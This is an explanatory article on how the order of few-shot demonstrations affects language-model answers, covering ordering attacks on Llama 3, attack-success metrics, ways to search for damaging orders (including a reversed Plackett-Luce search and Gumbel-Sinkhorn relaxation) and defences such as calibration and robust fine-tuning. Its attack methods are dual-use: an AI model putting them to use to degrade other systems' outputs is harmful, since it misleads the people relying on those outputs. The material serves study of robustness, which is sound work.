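# Adversarial orderings of few-shot demonstrations and training language models to withstand them

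## Few-shot prompts and the order of their examples

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by predicting which word or word fragment is likely to come next. A user can therefore set it a task by writing a passage whose natural continuation is the answer. One common way to do this is to write a few solved examples followed by an unsolved one, which the model then completes. Changing the order of the solved examples can change the model's answer, sometimes from right to wrong, even though the order is irrelevant to most tasks, such as labelling film reviews.

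Much of the vocabulary comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. In-context learning means doing a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights (the numbers that training sets). Each solved example is a demonstration, and a prompt with n of them is n-shot. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction. Brown and colleagues contrasted in-context learning with fine-tuning, which changes the weights and typically needs thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task. A few-shot prompt needs a handful, and one copy of the model can serve every task.

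### A three-shot prompt and its six orderings

The following prompt is for classifying the sentiment of a film review. It follows the pattern of one in *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021). The letters on the left are labels for the discussion, not part of the prompt.

```
A   Review: The plot drags.            Sentiment: Negative
B   Review: A warm, funny film.        Sentiment: Positive
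C   Review: I left before the end.     Sentiment: Negative
    Review: What a wonderful cast.     Sentiment:
```

The model supplies the missing last word. The same three demonstrations could equally stand in five other orders:

| Ordering | Labels from first to last |
|---|---|
| A B C | Negative, Positive, Negative |
| A C B | Negative, Negative, Positive |
| B A C | Positive, Negative, Negative |
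| B C A | Positive, Negative, Negative |
| C A B | Negative, Negative, Positive |
| C B A | Negative, Positive, Negative |

Every row uses the same demonstrations, word for word. Because A and C share a label, the six orderings produce only three label sequences. Only part of the effect of order comes from the sequence of labels.

A set of n demonstrations has n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible orderings. Two demonstrations have 2 orderings, four have 24 and eight have 40,320. Xu, Cohen and colleagues (2024) gave this last number in *In-Context Example Ordering Guided by Label Distributions* as their reason for sampling orderings instead of scoring them all. In their notation, π(D) is an ordering of the demonstration set D, and P(y | π(D), x) is the probability that the model assigns to answer y for a new input x. A model is order-invariant if this distribution is the same for every π.

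### From prompt to answer

A language model works on tokens, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) defines as the basic units of text. A token is often a word or a piece of one. The models discussed here do next-token prediction, which means they take a sequence of tokens and return a probability for every token that could follow. For the prompt above, we only need to compare the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" and take the larger. For a longer answer, the software appends a token, runs the model on the extended text, and repeats.

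Attention layers let the representation of one token draw on the representations of others. In decoder-only models such as GPT-3 and Meta's Llama models, a causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. In the ordering A B C, the tokens of B can therefore draw on A but not on C, while in C B A they can draw on C but not on A. The final review can draw on all three demonstrations in either ordering, but the network has computed the demonstrations' representations from different preceding text, which is one reason why order matters.

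Position encodings also make a model sensitive to the order of its demonstrations. Attention alone ignores token positions when it compares tokens, so designers add a signal that marks each token's place in the sequence or its distance from other tokens. If demonstration A moves from the first slot to the third, its words stay the same but their position signals change, and A is now next to the review the model has to judge.

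### Loss, average loss and cheap fine-tuning

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model's prediction is from the right answer. For next-token prediction, the loss is usually −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.11 when p is 0.9 and about 2.30 when p is 0.1, so a confident mistake produces a large loss.

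Ordinary training minimizes the average of this loss over the training data. Its formal name is empirical risk minimization (ERM). Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *PEARL*, write it for few-shot prompts as

$$\hat{\theta}_{ERM} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(p,x,y)\sim \hat{P}}\,[\ell(\theta; p, x, y)]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, p for the demonstrations in the order in which the training example lists them, x for the new input, y for the right answer, ℓ for the loss and P̂ for the training data. The weakness of this formula is that P̂ may leave out some orderings. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a three-shot example, with orderings numbered 0 to 5, in which the training data contain only orderings 0, 1 and 4. Orderings 2, 3 and 5 then contribute nothing to the average, so training can lower the loss without making the model good at them. The model may still do well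 on them if what it learned from the others carries over, but minimizing the loss doesn't guarantee this.

Changing every weight of a model with billions of weights takes a lot of memory, so many of the experiments on this problem use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction UV, so that the network uses W + UV. U is tall and thin, V is short and wide, and their shared inner dimension is the rank. For a W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, U and V together hold 65,536, or 0.4% of that. Chen and colleagues used this rank and could train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a single graphics card in 246 steps. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a similar set-up on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with rank 16 and 400 steps.

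### How much the order matters

Two papers from 2021 showed how much the order of demonstrations can affect accuracy. Zhao and colleagues gave the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 four demonstrations from SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences on which guessing scores about 50%, and tried every ordering. Accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4%, which was near the state of the art. In a two-shot prompt, swapping the demonstrations lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested all 24 orderings of four SST-2 demonstrations on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of several sizes and found a similar spread, with some orderings above 85% and others close to 50%. Using a larger model only partly solved the problem. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 was stable on SST-2, averaging 93.9% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points,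 but on Subj, which requires telling subjective sentences from objective ones, it averaged 71.2% with a standard deviation of 7.3 points.

Some of this comes from the labels. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 has a recency bias, a tendency to repeat answers that appear near the end of the prompt. After three positive demonstrations and a final negative one, the 2.7-billion-parameter model classified nearly 90% of the test reviews as negative. A model with that bias would lean towards "Positive" under the orderings A C B and C A B in the table above. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* finds a related bias in newer models, whose attention favours the last slots, though with twelve demonstrations other components offset this bias on average.

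Recency does not fully explain the effect of order, however. Lu and colleagues looked for a label sequence that did well across models and found none. Whether an ordering worked well also depended on the model. One that gave 88.7% on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 gave 51.6% on the 0.8-billion version. The ranking of the 24 orderings for the 2.7-billion GPT-3 had a correlation of just 0.05 with the ranking for the 175-billion one.

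In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (November 2025) measured order effects on fifteen newer models and compared them with the effect of choosing different demonstrations. For each task, they built ten sets of demonstrations, put each set in ten different orders, and scored each resulting prompt on 500 test items. Accuracy had an average standard deviation of 1.97 percentage points when only the order changed and 2.25 points, about 14% more, when only the set changed. Most earlier work had concentrated on which demonstrations to use, but these results suggest that their order deserves nearly as much attention.

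The two-point average standard deviation is not directly comparable to the 39-point range from 2021, which measures the gap between the worst and best orderings, and the average covers very uneven cases. Llama-3.1-8B, asked to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, averaged 32.6% over 128 orderings and reached 64.3% with the best of them. On grade-school arithmetic problems, the same model averaged 65.8% with a best of 69.6%. Accuracy over a whole test set can also hide changes on individual questions, because a model may score 80% with each of two orderings but miss different questions. Li and colleagues tested models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters plus GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5, but left out the full-size GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude models because of cost, so their results don't show how the largest systems behave.

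Adding more demonstrations does not reliably reduce sensitivity to order. Zhao and colleagues still saw high variance with 16 demonstrations, although that variance reflected both the choice of demonstrations and their order. Later studies on tasks that need no reasoning found that sensitivity to order shrinks as demonstrations are added. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports the reverse for reasoning tasks with demonstrations that spell out their intermediate steps. Across five random orderings of the same set, the standard deviation of accuracy grew with the number of demonstrations.

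### Picking an order, combining answers, changing the model

A good ordering is hard to recognize without a stock of labelled test cases, which a few-shot user by definition lacks. Lu and colleagues noticed that bad orderings tend to make a model give one label to almost everything. Their method first has the model generate unlabelled practice inputs. It then runs each candidate ordering on those inputs and computes the entropy of the predicted labels, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of inputs that receive a given label. Entropy is high when the labels are evenly spread. Using the four orderings with the highest entropy raised accuracy by a relative 13% on average across eleven classification tasks. In the simplest version of their method, Xu and colleagues use no practice inputs. They give the model an empty input and prefer orderings under which it favours no label. *PLR* (2026) uses the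 Plackett-Luce model, a probability distribution over rankings, to choose orderings.

If some labelled data are available, searching directly for a good ordering works well. On classification tasks, Li and colleagues recovered over 98% of the best ordering's accuracy by trying 16 to 32 orderings on a development set. But the selected orderings were specific to the dataset. An ordering chosen on one set of mathematics problems did no better than a random one on another set.

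A second response is to combine answers. One way is to run the prompt under several orderings and average the probabilities. The average over all n! orderings does not depend on the original order of the demonstrations, but eight demonstrations require 40,320 runs per answer. Batch-ICL, a 2024 method by Zhang and colleagues, avoids the factorial number of runs by splitting an n-shot prompt into n one-shot prompts and pooling the results. According to Chen and colleagues, this works for classification but harms the generation of longer text.

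The calibration method of Zhao and colleagues also corrects the output without changing the network. They replace the new input with a string that has no content, such as "N/A", and measure the model's bias toward each label. In one two-shot prompt, the model gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive. Dividing each label's later probabilities by its baseline removes the bias. A review with a 60% chance of being positive then scores 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative", so the answer changes to "Negative". Calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 points. When Lu and colleagues applied it to every ordering of two-shot prompts, accuracy rose but the variance between orderings stayed high.

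The following sections cover the remaining response, which is to change the model, by further training or by altering its attention, so that the ordering matters less. This takes more work at the start but adds none per answer. It also does not rely on whoever writes the prompt to choose a good order, which matters most when that person wants the model to fail. Chen and colleagues showed that a user can badly degrade the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a large share of test items just by rearranging the demonstrations. A provider could weaken such an attack by sorting all incoming demonstrations, say alphabetically, before they reach the model. But the software would have to detect where each demonstration begins and ends and determine that their order carries no meaning, and the alphabetical order might itself be a bad one for that model.

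## Defining an ordering attack and scoring it

An ordering attack makes a model's answer worse by reordering the demonstrations without changing their text. How much the attack matters and how it should be scored both depend on who chooses the order. An attacker who can pick a new order after reading each question can do much more damage than one who has to fix a single order in advance.

### Who controls the order

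Chen and colleagues describe the attack as a contest between a malicious user and a model provider. The user has a question and n demonstrations, and reorders the demonstrations until the model answers badly. The provider receives only the finished prompt.

It is hard to see what users gain by choosing a damaging order when only they will read the answers. They harm nobody else, and they could get a bad answer more easily by asking a bad question. The attack makes more sense if someone else relies on the result. For example, a company might test a rival's model with a damaging order and publish the low score. Even then, readers could ask for the prompts and rerun the test with the demonstrations shuffled.

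A third party is a more plausible attacker. Suppose an application puts the demonstrations from one file before every user's question. A contributor who reorders that file affects every later answer, and a colleague who reviews the change sees only familiar examples in a new order. But someone who can reorder the file can usually edit it too, and wrong labels or hidden instructions would probably do more harm than a bad order. A pure ordering attack is therefore most useful to someone who can move demonstrations but can't write them, which is unusual. *ObliInjection* (2025) considers the reverse case, where the attacker writes one segment of a prompt that an application assembles from several sources, but can't control where the segment lands. Its method finds text that leads the model to carry out the attacker's task wherever the segment appears.

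In some applications, a retriever chooses the demonstrations by searching a store of solved examples for those most relevant to the new question. *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (2024) studied attacks on the test input, the demonstrations and the retrieved data in such systems, and found that retrieval reduced the success rate of attacks on the test input by 4.87% compared with ordinary in-context learning. An outsider has no obvious way to control only the order, because that would require changing the retriever's ranking without changing any stored text. The realistic worry is that some questions will get a bad order by accident, since each question has its own demonstrations in its own order. For that risk, the average over orderings and the spread around it are more informative than the worst case.

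### What the attacker has to know

To find the worst order by trial, an attacker has to run the model and know the right answer in order to tell which output is worst, but doesn't need the model's weights. The network that Chen and colleagues train to propose damaging orders, which the next section explains, also takes the right answer as an input, so the malicious user they describe already knows it. An attacker who doesn't could look for an order that changes the model's usual answer, which is a decent substitute if the model is usually right.

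The attacker also needs access to the target model or something very close to it. Lu and colleagues found that an ordering's rank on one GPT model did little to predict its rank on another. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) found a similar result for wording in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*. They prepared ten paraphrases of each query and recorded which of the eleven versions each model handled worst. Three Llama 2 models of different sizes shared a worst version on only 2% of queries, and across all seven models in the study the overlap was close to zero. If orderings behave like wordings, an attacker can't expect an ordering found on a small free model to work on a large commercial one.

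Chen and colleagues call the attack difficult for providers to detect, which is true of the finished prompt. Every demonstration is genuine, the text contains no odd strings for a filter to catch, and an honest user could have sent the same order, as about half would with two demonstrations. The search for that order is easier to notice. Trying every ordering of six demonstrations on the provider's service takes 720 prompts that differ only in order, and the provider could spot them by sorting the demonstrations in each prompt and looking for repeats. But an attacker who has downloaded an open-weight model such as Llama 3 can search in private, and a provider that serves the same model then sees one ordinary prompt.

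### The attack success rate

Chen and colleagues count an attack on an item as successful if the item's score falls far enough below its average-order score. For a test set D and a threshold δ between 0% and 100%, the attack success rate is

$$ASR(D,\delta) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|} \mathbb{I}\left(\frac{\mu_i-\omega_i}{\mu_i} \ge \delta\right)$$

Here |D| is the number of items, μ_i is the average-order score on item i, and ω_i is the score under the order the attacker chose. The indicator 𝕀 is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. In an exhaustive search, the attacker tries all n! orderings, so ω_i is the worst-order score.

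Suppose the six orderings of three demonstrations score 0.60, 0.55, 0.50, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.20 on one item. The average score is 0.45 and the worst is 0.20. The relative drop is (0.45 − 0.20) / 0.45, or about 56%, so the attack succeeds at a 50% threshold but not at 60%.

Because the drop is relative, a small fall from a low average can count as a successful attack when a larger fall from a high average does not. At the 50% threshold, a fall from an average of 0.10 to 0.04 succeeds because it is a 60% drop, while a fall from 0.90 to 0.50 is a 44% drop and does not. The number of orderings also affects how hard the threshold is to reach, since the average includes the worst ordering. With only two orderings, the worse score must be at most a third of the better one for the drop to reach 50%.

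The threshold doesn't matter when each answer scores either 1 (right) or 0 (wrong). If the model gets an item right in 23 of 24 orderings, the item's average score is 0.96 and its worst is 0, which is a 100% drop. The drop is also 100% if the model gets the item right in only 1 of 24 orderings, and there is no drop if it always gets the item right. Every threshold above zero therefore gives the same attack success rate, which is the share of items that the model gets right in some orderings and wrong in others.

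If the model gets an item wrong in every order, the average is zero and the formula is undefined, so anyone using it has to choose how to treat such items. Suppose that out of 100 items, the model always gets 40 right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets the other 40 right only in some orders. The attack success rate is 40% if the 20 items that are always wrong count as failed attacks, and 50% if they are excluded. Under the first convention, a model can look more robust because it gets more items wrong in every order, since each of those items counts as a failed attack.

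Chen and colleagues scored answers with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference answer in the same order, with gaps allowed. The score is graded but depends on wording. For example, suppose the question is why a woman in a story went to a shop, and the reference answer is "she wanted to buy a gift". The answer "she wanted to buy a present" shares five of its six words with the reference and scores 0.83. "It was her friend's birthday" shares none and scores 0, though it may be an equally good answer. If one ordering produced the birthday answer and the rest produced the "present" answer, the formula would count this as a successful attack at every threshold. Some successes under this metric may therefore be changes of phrasing.

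### One worst order per item, or one for the whole test

There are two ways to compute a worst score over a test set of N items. If g(π, i) is the score on item i under ordering π, they are

$$W_{item} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{\pi}\, g(\pi,i) \qquad\qquad W_{test} = \min_{\pi}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(\pi,i)$$

The attacker chooses a separate ordering for each item in the per-item worst, but must use the same ordering for every item in the whole-test worst.

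These scores can differ widely even on a test with two questions and three demonstrations. If the model fails question 1 only in order A and question 2 only in order B, then orders A and B each score 50%, the other four orders score 100%, and the average over all six is 83%. The whole-test worst is 50%. The per-item worst is 0%, because the attacker can use A for question 1 and B for question 2, and the attack success rate is 100%.

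W_item, the per-item worst, can never be higher than W_test, the whole-test worst. The choice between them should depend on the threat. A malicious user who knows the question and its answer can choose an order for that question, so W_item applies. A contributor who rearranges a shared file sets one order for everyone, so W_test applies.

Li and colleagues measured whole-test variation and found a standard deviation of about two points. To apply the same order to different sets of demonstrations, they first sorted each set by a fixed rule, such as by label and then alphabetically, and then applied one permutation to all the sorted lists. GPT-5-nano had a standard deviation of 2.3 points from order and 2.0 from the choice of demonstrations, the lowest ratio of selection effect to order effect among their fifteen models. If accuracies follow a roughly normal distribution with a standard deviation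 of two points, the worst of 24 orderings should be about four points below the average. An attacker who reordered a shared file would gain only modestly from such a drop, but the 39-point range on the small GPT-3 model in 2021 shows that the effect has been much larger for some models.

### Every ordering on Llama 3

Chen and colleagues ran their exhaustive search on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, using two tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks with written instructions. Curiosity-based Dialog is a dialogue task, and TellMeWhy consists of questions about why something happened in a short story. They tested 100 items from each task, with two to six demonstrations per item. Testing with six demonstrations takes 72,000 runs per task. With a 50% threshold, the search succeeded on over 50% of the items in one task and over 80% in the other.

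Adding demonstrations generally raised the average-order score but could lower the worst-order score. The results for Llama 3 after ordinary fine-tuning show the same pattern. Over four tasks, the average-order score rose from 57.3 with two demonstrations to 57.8 with three and 59.7 with four, while the worst-order score fell from 49.4 to 38.3 to 30.6. Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to the rapidly growing number of orderings, some of which the model handles badly.

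*PEARL* gives the attack's success rate as "nearly 80%" in its abstract and "exceeding 80%" in its introduction. Both figures are close to the result for the more vulnerable of the two tasks, and the result for the other is much lower. An earlier workshop paper, *Simple Permutations Can Fool Llama* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2024), claims in its abstract that the attack can reach nearly 100% and that humans can't perceive it. These figures don't have to conflict, because the success rate can only rise as the threshold falls and tends to rise as the number of orderings grows. A percentage therefore means little without both the threshold and the number of orderings, which neither abstract gives.

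### How many failures chance would produce

A search that keeps the worst of many results will find bad ones even if order has no special effect. The following calculation is this reference's own and estimates how large that contribution could be. Suppose that each ordering fails on any given item with a probability of 10%, independently of the other orderings. The probability that at least one ordering fails is then

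$$1 - 0.9^{\,n!}$$

which is 19% with two demonstrations, 47% with three and 92% with four. With five it is over 99.99%. The model in this example is exactly as reliable with five demonstrations as with two, and only the number of attempts has changed.

By the same calculation, an attack success rate of 80% requires each ordering to fail on 24% of items with three demonstrations, 6.5% with four, and 0.2% with six. An 80% success rate could therefore describe a model that fails often under any single ordering or one that hardly ever does.

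For graded scores, if an item's scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest is expected to fall below the average by 0.56 standard deviations when there are 2 scores, 1.27 when there are 6, and 1.95 when there are 24. In the fine-tuned Llama 3 results above, the gap between average and worst with two demonstrations was 7.9 points, which implies a standard deviation of 14 points per item. The table shows the expected gap if that standard deviation stays the same as demonstrations are added.

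| Demonstrations | Orderings | Items with a failing order, at 10% per order | Expected gap, average to worst | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 19% | 7.9 (used to fit) | 7.9 |
| 3 | 6 | 47% | 17.7 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 24 | 92% | 27.3 | 29.1 |

We would expect most of the growth in the gap just from taking the minimum of more numbers. The fit is looser for individual tasks. On commonsense questions the gap grew from 4.0 to 23.3 points, where a constant spread would give 13.8, and on the dialogue task it grew from 14.5 to 41.6, where a constant spread would give 50.1. Real scores also lie between fixed limits and don't follow a normal curve. Still, the averages give little reason to think a typical reordering does more harm with four demonstrations than with two.

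The 47% figure assumes that failures are independent, but real failures probably cluster on hard items. If the model fails 10% of the time across six orderings, the share of items with at least one failure could be anywhere from 10%, if the same items fail in every order, to 60%, if no item fails twice. So 47% is only a reference point, but it shows that a worst-order score falls partly because it takes the worst result from several orderings.

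### Permuted answer options

Zong, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations*, had already run a similar search on the answer options of multiple-choice questions. They tried the options in different orders and stopped at the first wrong answer, so a question counted as correct only if the model got it right in every order. On MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions, accuracy fell from 40.9% to 6.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 64.8% to 40.4% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Unlike reordering demonstrations, reordering options can change the letter of the right answer, so this attack also benefits from any preference the model has for a particular letter.

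Zong and colleagues always took the option with the highest probability, which removes random sampling as a cause of failure. The number of attempts still matters. For comparison, they ran two milder tests, one that rotated the four options through the four positions and one that used three sets of symbols, such as Roman numerals in place of letters. Llama 2's accuracy was 27.3% under the rotations and 25.7% under the symbol changes, but 6.2% under all 24 orders. The full search lowered accuracy the most for ten of the eleven models. The exception, MPT-7B, scored 2.4% under rotation and 3.5% under all orders. This should be impossible with identical prompts, because the 24 orders include the rotations.

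They also tested whether a preference for certain positions explains the drop in accuracy. Wherever they put the right answer, Llama 2 scored above the 25% expected from guessing, so they concluded that the arrangement of the wrong options must matter too. They may be right, but the two tests are scored differently. The position test reports average accuracy for each slot, while the attack counts the worst result from up to 24 orderings of each question. A model can therefore beat chance in every slot and still get most questions wrong in at least one ordering.

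Questions with two options are better evidence of an order effect because an attack has only two orders to try. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 61.8% to 8.2% under attack. If accuracy were 61.8% in each order and errors were independent, the model would have answered 38% of the questions correctly in both. The actual result is much lower, so order clearly has an effect of its own here. We would expect this result if the model usually picks the same letter regardless of which answer is next to it.

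### Separating order from other variation

Chen and colleagues report neither their decoding settings nor any repeated runs of an unchanged prompt, so we can't tell from their success rates how much of the damage comes from order. A simple check would be to rerun the ordering that the search selected. If the failures in the 10% example come from random sampling, a search over 24 orderings finds a failure on 92% of items, but the selected ordering fails only 10% of the time when rerun. An ordering that is bad for an item keeps failing. A real attacker also needs the failure to repeat, because the search has to finish before the attack begins.

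Whether repeated runs vary depends on how the software picks each token. It can draw one at random according to the model's probabilities, or it can always take the most probable one, which is known as greedy decoding. Several recent benchmarks measure this variation directly. *DecoyCount* (2026), which tests models on visual counting problems, ran each model three times in each condition, including GPT-6 Astra. The pooled standard deviation was 0.70 percentage points, so it treats a difference of less than 1.93 points between two single runs as no difference. *JudgeSense* (2026), on language models that grade other models' answers, sends the same prompt a second time and uses the result as a baseline:

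$$\Delta JSS = JSS_{para} - JSS_{rep}$$

JSS is a stability score, labeled "para" for a paraphrased prompt and "rep" for a repeated one. If the score were 0.90 after paraphrasing and 0.95 after repetition, the effect of wording would be 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05.

A worst-order score needs a different version of this control because it is the lowest of many results rather than the result of one comparison. With four demonstrations, the control would run one fixed ordering 24 times, keep the lowest score on each item, and compute an attack success rate from those scores in the usual way. Only the excess over that rate could come from changing the order.

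Under greedy decoding, repeated runs should give the same answer, so any remaining damage comes from the prompt. But other harmless changes to the prompt might do as much damage as reordering. *Compared to What?* (2026) compares the effects of changes to medical triage prompts with those of repeated sampling and paraphrasing. Some of the effects were larger than sampling noise but no different from the effect of a paraphrase. In the study by Cao and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an average win rate against GPT-4 of 29.2% over eleven wordings of each query, and 9.4% on the worst wording of each, a fall of 68%. The 24 orderings of four demonstrations lowered the fine-tuned Llama 3's score by 49%. The models, tasks and metrics are too different for a ranking, but the comparison makes it doubtful that reordering is unusually harmful.

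A fair test would give each possible cause the same number of attempts on the same items. For four demonstrations, that means 24 orderings with the wording fixed, 24 harmless rewordings with the order fixed, and 24 repeats of one unchanged prompt. If the attack success rates were 60%, 58% and 30% respectively, random sampling could account for about half of the apparent vulnerability to reordering, and reordering would be hardly worse than rewording. A comparison of prompts of different lengths should also try the same number of orderings at each length, such as six random ones whether the prompt has three demonstrations or six. If the worst score among the six still falls as demonstrations are added, the model has become more sensitive to their order.

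## Finding a damaging order without trying them all

Ten demonstrations have 3,628,800 orderings, so an attacker can't test them all on every question. But the attacker only needs an order that makes the model answer incorrectly, even if it isn't the worst one. How hard it is to find one depends on how common such orders are and how much access the attacker has to the model.

### Random orders

If a share q of an item's orderings are bad, the probability that k random draws include at least one of them is

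$$1-(1-q)^k$$

To have a 95% chance of finding a bad ordering, an attacker needs 5 random draws if half of the orderings are bad, 29 if a tenth are, and 299 if one in a hundred is. The number of draws depends only on this share, so adding demonstrations can make exhaustive search impractical without making random search any harder, as long as the share stays the same. Ten demonstrations have 5,040 times as many orderings as six, but if 10% are bad in both cases, 29 draws are enough for both.

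Random sampling does poorly when bad orderings are very rare. If only one of 720 orderings spoils the answer, a random sample of 20 different orderings includes it 2.8% of the time. The disadvantage is smaller with graded scores. If an item's scores follow a normal curve, the lowest of 20 is about 1.9 standard deviations below the average, and the lowest of 720 is about 3.1 below. Sampling 20 orderings therefore finds about 60% of the maximum drop with under 3% of the runs. A cleverer search should be compared with the worst of many random orderings, not just with a single one.

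### Learning from the orders already tried

Random sampling ignores the results of earlier draws. If the bad orders found so far all end with the same demonstration, it makes sense to try more orders that end that way. *PLR*, from March 2026, applies this idea to the search for good orders. It gives each demonstration i a score θ_i and fills the slots from first to last, drawing each demonstration from those that remain with a probability proportional to exp(θ_i). This is the Plackett-Luce distribution, under which an ordering π has the probability

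$$P(\pi) = \prod_{r=1}^{n}\frac{\exp(\theta_{\pi_r})}{\sum_{j=r}^{n}\exp(\theta_{\pi_j})}$$

Suppose exp(θ) is 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. A comes first with probability 3/6, and B then comes second with probability 2/3, so the order A B C has probability 1/3. The reverse order, C B A, has probability 1/6 × 2/5 = 1/15.

To draw from this distribution quickly, the software adds a separate random number to each score and sorts the demonstrations by the totals, from highest to lowest. The random numbers must come from the Gumbel distribution for the orders to have exactly the probabilities in the formula. The software can generate each one by drawing u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computing −log(−log u).

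The search starts with equal scores. In each of 15 rounds it draws 15 orderings, measures their accuracy on labelled examples, keeps the best three, and adjusts the scores so that similar orderings become more likely. It then draws ten orderings from the final distribution and returns the one that does best on separate labelled examples. It tests 235 orderings in total, whether there are four demonstrations or 32.

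An attacker could reverse this search by keeping the worst three orderings in each round and returning the worst of the final ten. *PLR* tests only the search for good orders, so it is unknown how well the reversed version would work. A rough guide is how much the original search gains over random sampling with the same number of candidates. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with four demonstrations, average accuracy over five classification tasks was 73.3% for random sampling and 73.7% for the Plackett-Luce search. With 32 demonstrations, it was 78.0% and 79.8%. Four demonstrations have only 24 orderings, and more than 200 random draws will almost certainly include all of them, so the 0.4-point difference can't come from better searching. The gains were sometimes larger with more demonstrations. On Subj, with 16 demonstrations and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, accuracy was 79.7% for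 random sampling and 85.2% for the search.

One set of scores can make B likely to come early, but it can't represent that B does harm only right after A, because the relative chances of any two remaining demonstrations are the same whatever came before. *PLR* also tested a mixture of four sets of scores, which can represent some of these interactions. The mixture made little difference on average, reaching 78.7% for Llama 3.1 with 16 demonstrations, compared with 78.4% for a single set.

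The reversed search would suit the contributor who rearranges a shared file, because it finds one order for a whole task. With 1,000 labelled examples, 800 for the 15 rounds and 200 for the final choice, it could need up to 182,000 runs, though the attacker would need to run the search only once. It is less useful against a single question scored as right or wrong, because all orderings tie until one produces a wrong answer, which is all the attacker needs. To guide the search before that point, the attacker would need a graded score, such as the probability that the model gives to the right answer.

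### Making an ordering adjustable by small steps

The searches described so far need only the model's outputs. An attacker who has the weights can also compute a gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each input number. But an ordering can't change by a small amount, since a demonstration is either in the first slot or it isn't. The usual solution is to search over blends of orderings and convert the result to an actual ordering.

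A permutation matrix represents an ordering as a square table of zeros and ones, with one row per slot and one column per demonstration. The ordering C A B is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

because slot 1 holds the third demonstration, slot 2 the first and slot 3 the second. A doubly stochastic matrix also has rows and columns that each sum to one, but its entries can be fractions. An entry of 0.7 in the top right corner would mean that slot 1 holds 70% of C, blended with 30% of the others. Text can't be blended in this way. But a language model starts by turning each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and software can average those. Every doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices, so the enlarged search space contains only real orderings and blends of them.

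In *Learning Latent Permutations with Gumbel-Sinkhorn Networks* (2018), Mena, Belanger and colleagues describe how to get such a matrix from any square table of scores. They use the Sinkhorn operator, which replaces each score x with exp(x) to make it positive, divides each row by its sum, and then divides each column by its sum. Dividing the columns changes the row sums, so the operator repeats the two divisions. Richard Sinkhorn proved in 1964 that the result converges to a doubly stochastic matrix.

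Suppose there are two demonstrations, A and B. In slot 1, A scores 2 and B scores 0. In slot 2, each scores 1. The table shows what happens to these scores.

| Step | Slot 1: A, B | Slot 2: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Exponentials | 7.389, 1.000 | 2.718, 2.718 |
| Divide rows | 0.881, 0.119 | 0.500, 0.500 |
| Divide columns | 0.638, 0.193 | 0.362, 0.807 |
| Divide rows | 0.768, 0.232 | 0.310, 0.690 |
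| Divide columns | 0.713, 0.251 | 0.287, 0.749 |
| Limit | 0.731, 0.269 | 0.269, 0.731 |

The ordering A B scores 2 + 1 = 3, and B A scores 0 + 1 = 1. The blend is therefore closer to A B, but slot 1 still contains 27% of B.

To make the blend sharper, the software divides all scores by a temperature τ before it takes exponentials. With two demonstrations, the diagonal entries converge to

$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\Delta/2\tau)}$$

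where Δ is the difference between the two totals, which is 2 here. At a temperature of 1 this gives the 0.731 in the table. At 0.1 it gives 0.99995, which is almost a pure A B, and at 10 it gives 0.525, which is nearly an even mix.

For larger matrices there is no such simple formula, but Mena and colleagues prove that temperature has the same effect. If S is the Sinkhorn operator and X the table of scores, then

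$$S(X/\tau) = \arg\max_{P}\; \langle P, X\rangle + \tau\, h(P)$$

P ranges over the doubly stochastic matrices. The term ⟨P, X⟩ is the sum of each score times the matching entry of P. The entropy, h(P) = −Σ P_ij log P_ij, is zero for a permutation matrix and highest for an even blend of orderings. The operator therefore balances a high total score against an even blend, and the temperature sets how much weight evenness gets. As the temperature falls to zero, the result becomes the single ordering with the highest total, unless two orderings tie for it.

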